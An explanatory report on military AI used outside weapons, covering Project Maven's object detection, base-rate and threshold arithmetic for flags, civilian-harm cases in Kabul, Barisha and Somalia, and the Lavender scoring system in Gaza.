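# Military AI beyond weapons: pattern recognition, data fusion, planning, electronic warfare and cyber operations

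## What military autonomy beyond weapons covers

Military autonomy beyond weapons is the use of software to carry out military tasks other than guiding and firing weapons. Autonomy here means that a system can carry out a task without a human directing each step. Armed forces use such software to search drone and satellite imagery, link intelligence reports, draft plans, keep friendly forces apart, identify radio and radar signals, and defend or attack computer networks. Most of these programs are decision support systems, which gather and process data and provide information or recommendations to people who decide.

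Military uses of AI beyond weapons have drawn less diplomatic attention than autonomous weapons, which long dominated discussion of military AI at the United Nations. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) counted 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target. They range from filtering sensor data to scheduling transport. She suggested that decision makers may find AI less controversial in these tasks partly because it is less visible.

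### One car, from camera to order

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, US commanders had to decide whether a white Toyota Corolla was a threat. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led US forces in the region, later said in a briefing transcribed by CNN (2021) that in 36 hours they had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. One recurring report was that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in its next attack. As many as six Reaper drones watched the compound that seemed the strongest lead. Drone crews followed one such car for eight hours before US forces struck it. The strike killed ten Afghan civilians, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

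The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the error to "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", The Intercept (2021) reported. Janes quoted him telling reporters that the correlation of the intelligence with a particular house and car had probably broken down. He did not fault the intelligence itself.

Said was describing failures of people and procedure, but software can now take part in nearly every step those people took. A program can steer the drone's camera. A vision model can draw a box around each vehicle in the video and label its type. Tracking software can keep identifying the car as the same one when it passes behind buildings, and so combine separate sightings into a track, a maintained record of where one object is and how it moves. Fusion software can compare that track with intercepted calls and informants' reports and propose that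 they all concern the same car. The Kabul judgement failed at this step. A scoring model can rank the car against other suspects. Planning software can list the aircraft within range, match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to bystanders. An officer then approves or refuses. If the officer approves, software can write the order in the required format, send it to the crew and later help assess the damage.

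An early mistake in this chain carries into the later steps. If the fusion step attaches a report to the wrong Corolla, every later program can work as designed and still produce results for the wrong car.

### Autonomy belongs to tasks

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action of a system" automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. The definition applies to individual actions rather than whole systems. A drone can take off, follow a route and fly home after losing its radio link with nobody at the controls, while a person still decides on every strike. Labelling the whole aircraft autonomous or not autonomous therefore doesn't show which actions a person controls.

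Four degrees of autonomy describe most tasks. Software that shows information might put a car and the reports about it on a screen, leaving the conclusion to an analyst. Software that recommends might rank the car first among forty vehicles or propose a drone to follow it. Software that acts after approval prepares a step and waits for a person's consent, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Software that acts under supervision proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, it might turn a camera to keep the car in view.

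These are working labels, not an official scale. The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and advised the department to abandon the levels. It objected that a system can be at several levels at once, which is not a problem if each label applies to a single task. It also objected that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how work is divided between computer and operator. This second objection still applies to some extent, because a system with little autonomy can have a great deal of influence. A filter that only displays information also determines what operators don't see, so they never review the reports it leaves out.

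### What a decision support system does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI-enabled decision support system by six functions. Several of its examples come from Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for mapping, intelligence and targeting.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
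|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of data and keeps one knowledge base up to date | Combines imagery, weather, supply records and the positions of friendly units |
| Generate | Produces information to suit one user's job | Tells a logistics planner which units will probably run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | Lets a staff rearrange a process so that several steps run in parallel |
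| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after a human approves |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | Removes classified details that a recipient may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Reads the status of guns from the Army's artillery control software, so that nobody retypes it |

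A single product can perform these functions with different degrees of autonomy. For example, it may ingest data continuously with light supervision and recommend a resupply plan, but send nothing until an officer approves.

Ingesting, generating and enabling concern what people know, while automating and interfacing affect the actions that follow, where the line between a support system and a weapon starts to blur. In a 2024 talk, General John Cogbill of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps said the corps's early exercises involved taking in data, using machine learning to find possible targets, and passing those targets digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an example in which soldiers used detection software to find training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. They sent targets from an intelligence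 cell to the fire-control software of an artillery brigade in Nevada, and the brigade then fired live rounds.

Software found the objects and relayed the message to the guns, with a human giving approval in between. In engineering terms, that approval separates such a chain from an autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

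Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not dispute that a human formally decides, but they worry about what the software has done by then. In their imagined example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The software generates one, flags that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of escape against the risk to bystanders. They face a real and hard decision, but the software has supplied the target, the options and the estimate of harm. They can correct an error in any of these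 only if they have time and an independent source to check against.

According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the ultimate goal for Maven Smart System is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a staff of twenty divided those decisions evenly, with one person to each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

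### Four measures of error

Any claim that such software "works" needs numerical evidence, in which four terms recur. The detection rate is the share of real objects or events a system finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is how common the thing being sought is among everything examined.

The base rate is the easiest to forget. Suppose a program examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 carry weapons, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It finds 9 of the 10 armed vehicles and wrongly flags about 100 of the others. Its precision is roughly 8 percent, so eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles carried weapons, the same program would make 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, and its precision would rise to 91 percent. The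 same software can therefore be useful against an armoured column and dangerous in city traffic. A commander cannot judge how far to trust a flag from the detection rate alone.

### From decision trees to agents

Decision support is much older than the present interest in AI. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date it to the 1970s, when such systems relied on intricate decision trees, branching sets of questions and rules that designers wrote by hand. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that once operators switched on the automatic mode, these systems could engage incoming missiles and aircraft using rules that encoded expert knowledge. Aegis and Patriot are weapons, but they show that armed forces delegated urgent judgements to software long before machine learning became practical for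 the purpose. With machine learning, developers train a model on large numbers of examples instead of writing out each rule.

Project Maven brought that method to American drone video. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first gave the team the narrow task of helping analysts with video from the campaign against Islamic State, using software that detects and classifies objects and raises alerts. The team was to organise the labelling of data, find computing power, and fit algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. It began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a Department of Defense news article, Drew Cukor, an officer on the project, said the immediate focus was 38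 classes of object. According to the article, analysts were then overwhelmed by millions of hours of video.

Google supplied technology for the project. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* recounts that details of Google's role spread among its employees within a year of the memo. The company described the work as non-offensive, but many employees did not accept that reading drone video was so separate from the strikes that might follow. After they protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Project Maven continued with other suppliers.

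CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how Maven Smart System, which is built on software from the data company Palantir, took shape through the XVIII Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison covers headcount but not how many of the targets were correct.

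The Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users in 2025, and more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the newer work is unrelated to targeting. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He also said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In November the Pentagon renamed his office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

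Large language models, which produce and summarise text, are the latest addition. They have developed faster than specialists expected. In 2023 the experts Grand-Clément consulted disagreed over whether software could already extract the key points from a body of data or would only be able to in the "near future", which she set at 2035. Today the Ask Sage platform offers US government staff language models for data analysis, coding and procurement. It also offers AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a goal through many steps. The German armed forces use a comparable product, iFinder, to search and summarise their own documents.

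### One label for unlike systems

A face-recognition service, a rule-based air-defence system and an office chatbot can all be called "military AI", but they have little else in common. Wood and colleagues therefore argue that people should, as far as possible, stop debating, criticising or regulating "military AI" as a single category, because a criticism that is sound for one system may be irrelevant to another.

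Military AI systems outside weapons differ in how they fail and in how much risk they carry. The face recognition system that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine can match the wrong person, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer sells software that transcribes and translates intercepted radio communications, and a model trained on too little of a dialect may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Software that predicts aircraft repairs may have the least data on the worst failures, because a failure that destroys an aircraft often destroys the data too. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching the department's own regulations, carries comparatively little risk because it mainly retrieves documents and seldom writes them. A single rule for all these systems would be either too strict for GAMECHANGER or too lax for face recognition.

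The argument has limits, and Wood and colleagues concede some of them. A tool that processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets, though the consequences differ. Almost every system also shares some weaknesses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list training data that does not match the battlefield, confident but wrong classifications, and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Large platforms also join many components, so a modest error in a "low-risk" component can become the input to a grave decision. In Kabul, a wrongly matched report became the input to such a decision, although no AI was involved.

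"AI" is still too broad a label for these functions, although judging any one component also requires considering where its output goes. An image detector needs to be tested against images, a planning tool against plans, and a jammer against signals that are new to it, and no overall score for "AI" can replace these tests. This report therefore takes the functions one at a time, starting with the search of images and video, the task for which the Pentagon founded Project Maven.

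## Finding objects in images and video

Object detection software finds and labels things such as vehicles, ships and people in pictures. Armed forces wanted it because their cameras recorded more than their analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and that no one ever reviewed some of the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping up would therefore have taken about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

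The objects are also small, and their owners often hide them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for US forces and took over Maven's image detectors in 2023. While director of NGA, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face at an airport passport gate fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, whereas an object that NGA needs to identify from space fills about 0.02 percent.

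### From labelled images to a flag

To train a detector, annotators draw a box around each object in thousands of pictures and label it. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) draws on her time as NGA's director for analysis and writes that negative examples, pictures without the object, often matter as much as positive ones. A model trained on a thousand missile launchers and hardly any fuel trucks has had little chance to learn to tell them apart. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists a plan to buy more than $700 million of labelling, probably over several years.

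During training, the model proposes boxes and names for the objects in a labelled image. The training software measures how much these differ from the annotator's and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, developers test the model on labelled images they had held back. They commonly count an object as found if the overlap between the model's box and the annotator's is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

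Software cuts a large satellite picture into tiles, or a video into frames, and runs the model on each one. For every suspected object, the model produces a box, a label such as "launcher" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the detections, but it isn't necessarily the probability that a detection is correct. Far fewer than 90 percent of the detections that score 0.9 may be correct, especially if the new images differ from the training images. Someone has to set a threshold, and only detections that score above it reach the analyst. Maven Smart System shows them as yellow boxes on the picture.

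A person then accepts or rejects each flag. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. They confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Developers can add the reviewers' corrections to the training images and train the model again. But reviewers who look only at flagged tiles can correct false alarms, not misses, unless another source reveals the misses. Retraining may therefore reduce only the false alarms. Pierson writes that, inside the US government, secrecy rules also routinely keep developers from the images they would need for retraining, and approval processes prevent changes to an approved model even as an adversary changes its equipment.

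### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose analysts are searching one million image tiles for 100 missile launchers, with at most one per tile. Their detector has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

- True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9 percent

More than 90% of the detector's flags are wrong, because tiles without a launcher outnumber tiles with one by 10,000 to 1. The detector is still very useful for searching, because it reduces a million tiles to about 1,100 and raises the share that contain a launcher from one in 10,000 to just under one in ten. A flag from this detector is not sufficient grounds for firing at a location.

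Moving the threshold changes the balance. The rates in the table are invented, apart from those in the middle row, which repeat the example. The last column assumes that an analyst spends 30 seconds on each flag.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Launchers found | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 84 |
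| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 9 |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% | 1.5 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% | 0.5 |

The right row depends on the job. A staff watching for preparations to launch a nuclear missile might accept 84 hours of checking, split among many people, to avoid missing four more launchers, but a staff with one analyst and an hour to spare can't. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both takes a better model, better images or a further check.

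Human review is one such check, and its value depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose they keep 95 percent of the true flags at the middle threshold and reject 95 percent of the false ones. About 90 launchers and 50 harmless objects would remain, so more than a third of the objects they confirmed as launchers would be something else. The section on mental workload covers why reviewers let errors through.

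Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. In the example, five launchers remain in nearly 999,000 unflagged tiles. A team that searched 10,000 of those tiles by hand, chosen at random, would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one launcher. An armed force can therefore track its detector's precision from day to day, but in wartime it can barely measure the detection rate. It has to rely on tests with known answers, which may not resemble wartime conditions.

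This complicates one of Pierson's recommendations. She reports that American analysts still scan much imagery by hand, and she wants machine detection to become the default, with manual scanning reserved for cases that require it. That would save a lot of labour, but it would also remove one of the few ways to discover what the detector has missed.

### When the scene differs from the training images

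A detection rate describes how a detector performs on a particular set of images, and the same detector can do much worse on another set. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven's developers had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and narrowed them to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

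Civilian researchers have met the same problem. R&D World describes a 2018 experiment in which Caltech researchers tested animal detectors on pictures from twenty automatic wildlife cameras. The detectors did extremely well at the locations used in training and poorly at new ones. One likely reason is that a model can learn features of the background along with those of the animal. Armed forces often fight in places where they have few earlier pictures, so tests at familiar locations will tend to overstate how well their detectors will work in combat.

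Image resolution also limits what a model can recognise. A vehicle seven metres long is about 14 pixels long when each pixel spans half a metre, but only two or three when each pixel spans three metres, and no amount of training can recover the missing detail. Users also need different levels of detail. Pierson notes that many analysts only need to know that an object is a tank. Targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two similar Russian tanks, and labels for such fine distinctions are hard to obtain and soon go out of date.

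An opponent can also create the mismatch on purpose. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an experiment, from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in which US Marines got past a detector by hiding under a box or disguising themselves as trees. That detector is now old, and developers could add boxes and disguises to the training set, but they would still be reacting to tricks they had already seen.

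Sometimes the training images don't exist. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's developers tried to build a submarine detector, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Pierson writes that newer foundation models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to a task, need fewer purpose-made labels. These models should help with unfamiliar terrain, but images of hidden weapons will be rare in any collection.

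Some tasks don't require software to name every object correctly. Change detection, for example, compares pictures of one place over time and flags the differences. Pierson describes how China watches the South China Sea by combining satellite images with ships' transponder signals and coastal sensors, and flags unusual loitering or new construction. She attributes the advantage to constant coverage rather than perfect classification of every vessel. She says Israel also uses computer vision as a first pass, to direct analysts to movement near known sites. A false alarm in this kind of work wastes some of an analyst's time, but it does far more harm if the next step is a strike.

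### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The early results were poor. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan a year later. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson also wrote that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

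In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in Ukraine, long after its deployment there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre.

These numbers measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. "More than half wrong" refers to precision. Ten errors per square kilometre is a density of false alarms, which can't be converted into precision without knowing how many real targets were in the same area. "Success rate" and "accuracy" could mean several things, and none of these figures comes with the threshold that produced it. All of them describe older models, and image recognition has improved greatly since the first ones.

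NGA has made a public claim about the accuracy of its current models but given no figure. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives with which Maven has helped military commands. The agency's public figures measure speed and volume, which don't show whether the models have become more or less accurate. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that latency, the delay before detections arrive, had improved by 80 percent in a year. He also said, in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, that computer vision had helped analysts get through 40 percent more imagery in a year.

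In September 2024 NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit models, which evaluates how, and how robustly, a model was developed and tested, according to NGA (2024). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies into a 90-day version. Accreditation can show that a developer tested a model properly, but outsiders would still need the results, broken down by terrain and type of object, to judge how far a commander should trust the model's detections.

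### The strike at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving their friend Barakat Barakat home in a van. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed the cousins and blew off Barakat's right arm. Barakat has said they were returning from work at an olive press.

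The US military denied harming civilians. The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, according to Michigan Public (2023), which carried an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR. NPR sued for the military's confidential report on the incident and obtained a redacted copy. It concluded from the documents and aerial images that troops had fired the warning shots only seconds before they hit the van, leaving the driver almost no time to stop, WFDD reported. The military had also cited secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, an assessment that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls untrue. The Pentagon later opened a second review, Connecticut Public (2024) reported. The Pentagon never released the results, Shabibi writes.

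By the usual measures, the detector succeeded at Barisha, because it found a vehicle that people had missed. It did not assess whether the men inside were a threat. Even a model that found every vehicle in a province without error would not show a commander who was in them. As such detectors improve, people have to make decisions about more vehicles, and those decisions still depend on other evidence.

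### Somalia before and after Maven

A single case can't show whether detection software raises or lowers civilian harm overall. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an article by Shabibi that tried to examine many strikes together. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version on Airwars' site, cites Manson's reporting that Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that month with its records for the two years after.

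Airwars counts strikes that the US military has declared and strikes that others attribute to it. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if the claim has two or more credible sources. By early 2020 it had recorded 61 events in Somalia since 2007 with alleged civilian harm, of which 31 were either rated "fair" or confirmed by the US military's Africa Command. The totals for the two periods come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

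| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153), but this increase may be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a gap of that size would appear about one time in four or five even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

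A larger difficulty is that other things changed besides Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that nine months earlier, in March 2017, the Trump administration had reclassified parts of the country as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules could by themselves produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. The comparison doesn't hold them constant, since they applied for about the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period.

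It is also unclear how much operators used Maven in the "after" period. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only gradually saw some value in it. A simple before-and-after comparison counts every strike from December 2017 on as one made with AI, including those from weeks or months when the software may have been disconnected.

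To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need to compare strikes that relied on it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes relied on AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, according to Bot Mutiny. He also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair for the Somali data, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either, though a reader may infer from the article's headline that it did.

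The military itself may also lack the records. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The military later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. *'We want to use it for everything'* (The Independent, 2026) reports that Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" what part AI had played. Less information is now public about strikes in Somalia. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there in 2026 by early December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

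### The case that better detection protects civilians

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and several people who built Maven agree. *Point, click, destroy* describes their most concrete evidence, a test using video from a planned American drone strike. Just before the launch, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had been in view for 40 seconds. When the team ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second.

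The analyst and the software worked from the same footage, so changes in strike rules or terrain can't explain the difference, as they might in Somalia. But this is only one clip. A convincing test would replay many recorded strikes, with and without bystanders, and count how often people and software missed someone or raised a false alarm. A false alarm delays a strike, but a bystander who goes undetected may die, so a commander who wants to protect bystanders should choose a low detection threshold and accept more false alarms. A detector tuned to nominate targets with few false alarms would need a lower threshold for this use.

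A fair comparison must also count the errors people make without such software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. These cases show that human targeting sets a low standard in some respects. They are weaker evidence that object detection would help, because labelling each target "building" would not have identified it as an embassy or a hospital.

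The same doubt applies to the Kabul strike of August 2021, in which Maven had no part. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten civilians killed would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. But the Air Force inspector general traced the mistaken strike to the way people connected intelligence reports with a particular car. Better detection might have shown who was near the car, but it would not have corrected the belief that the car belonged to Islamic State.

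A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say such software will save lives without saying how. Kraus answers that software can quickly spot civilians whom humans might miss, but he considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to strike more often. In the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before. If better detection halved the civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes rose tenfold, five times as many civilians would die.

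## Flagging people and predicting attacks from intelligence records

Armed forces use software to analyze intelligence records, such as phone calls, contacts, movements and past attacks. The software estimates things an object detector can't determine from images, such as whether the driver of a van belongs to an armed group or whether an attack is coming.

When a system flags someone as a member of an armed group, its output is much harder to check than an object detected in an image. A reviewer who doubts that a box on a satellite image contains a tank can look at the image again or order a sharper one. Membership isn't visible in a phone record, so the reviewer has to weigh the flag against other records, often from the same collection, and may never learn whether it was correct.

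### From known militants to a score for everyone

Developers begin with a list of people whom intelligence officers already regard as militants. They then turn everyone's records into features, which are measurable facts about each person. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, recounts examples from a book that Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, published under a pen name. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A training program finds the combinations of features that set the known militants apart, and the resulting model scores the whole population. Officers then choose a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list.

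The list of known militants is never complete, so the people missing from it are not reliable examples of civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which a Unit 8200 officer described a tool that used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for training on a list of this kind. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender, the Israeli military's program for scoring people in Gaza, or something built on the same technology. In the simplest version of the method, a model estimates how likely a person with certain features is to be on the known list, and developers then correct for the militants it leaves out:

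chance of being a militant = chance of being on the known list ÷ share of all militants on the known list

Suppose 10 percent of the people with a certain profile are on the list. If the list covers a fifth of all militants, half of the people with that profile are militants (0.10 ÷ 0.20). If it covers two fifths, a quarter are. Nobody can count the militants who are missing from the list, so analysts have to guess what share of all militants it covers.

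The formula also assumes that known militants are a random sample of all militants, which was probably untrue in Gaza. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. A model trained mostly on better-known militants would then have been used to find junior operatives, who may have behaved differently.

The labels also depend on how "Hamas operative" is defined. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Another source asked whether the term covers a former member, or someone who helps Hamas without a salary. A model trained with civil defence workers labelled as operatives will also give higher scores to other civilians who communicate in the same way.

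War can also change what a feature indicates. One source said that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, or give them to friends and relatives. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to UN figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Sariel had listed a new phone and a new address as signs of a militant, but both had become common among civilians. The Israeli military has not said publicly whether or how its developers adjusted for this.

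### What a lower cut-off adds

In an invented example, a model scores people from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble known militants, and those whose scores reach a cut-off go on a list. A lower cut-off makes the list longer, and the people it adds resemble known militants less than those already on it.

| Cut-off | People added | Militants among them | Total on list | Non-militants on list | Precision |
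|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 40,000 | 19,000 | 53% |

The last step doubles the list, but 14,000 of the 20,000 people it adds are not militants. If staff checked the model at a cut-off of 90 and then lowered the cut-off to 70, they would still be quoting a precision of 90 percent, although the actual precision would be lower.

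Something like this may have happened in Gaza. The senior officer told Abraham that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly, the unit attacked at a lower threshold. He also said the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broad enough to include police officers and civil defence personnel.

### Lavender in the first weeks of the war

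Abraham's account is based on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. In earlier wars, they said, the military marked only a few dozen senior commanders for attack in their homes, and officers investigated each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military widened this group of targets to include every member of Hamas's military wing. Lavender, which had been an auxiliary tool, marked as many as 37,000 people.

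About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The sources said the military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The people wrongly selected included relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

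The 90 percent figure is the only known test result for Lavender. It is the share of flagged people whom checkers judged to be correctly identified, so it doesn't show how many militants the software missed. With 300 cases, the true figure would probably lie between 87 and 93 percent, so sampling error is a minor problem. It is less clear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, but elsewhere he treats the other 10 percent as people outside the military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, the share of actual fighters was below 90 percent.

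The 90 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the longest list, which had 37,000 names. At that precision, about 33,300 of them would be real militants, while Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at roughly 30,000. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also used to identify, could make up the difference, but only if the software had found nearly every militant in the territory. More likely, precision had fallen by the time the list reached its peak, or the definition of a militant had widened.

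The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems and reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, two pieces of human-derived intelligence had to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military cut this to one when the war began, and others said some soldiers attacked without any. Practice could differ between units and weeks, so these reports are compatible with the 20-second figure, but they make it unsafe to treat 20 seconds as the norm.

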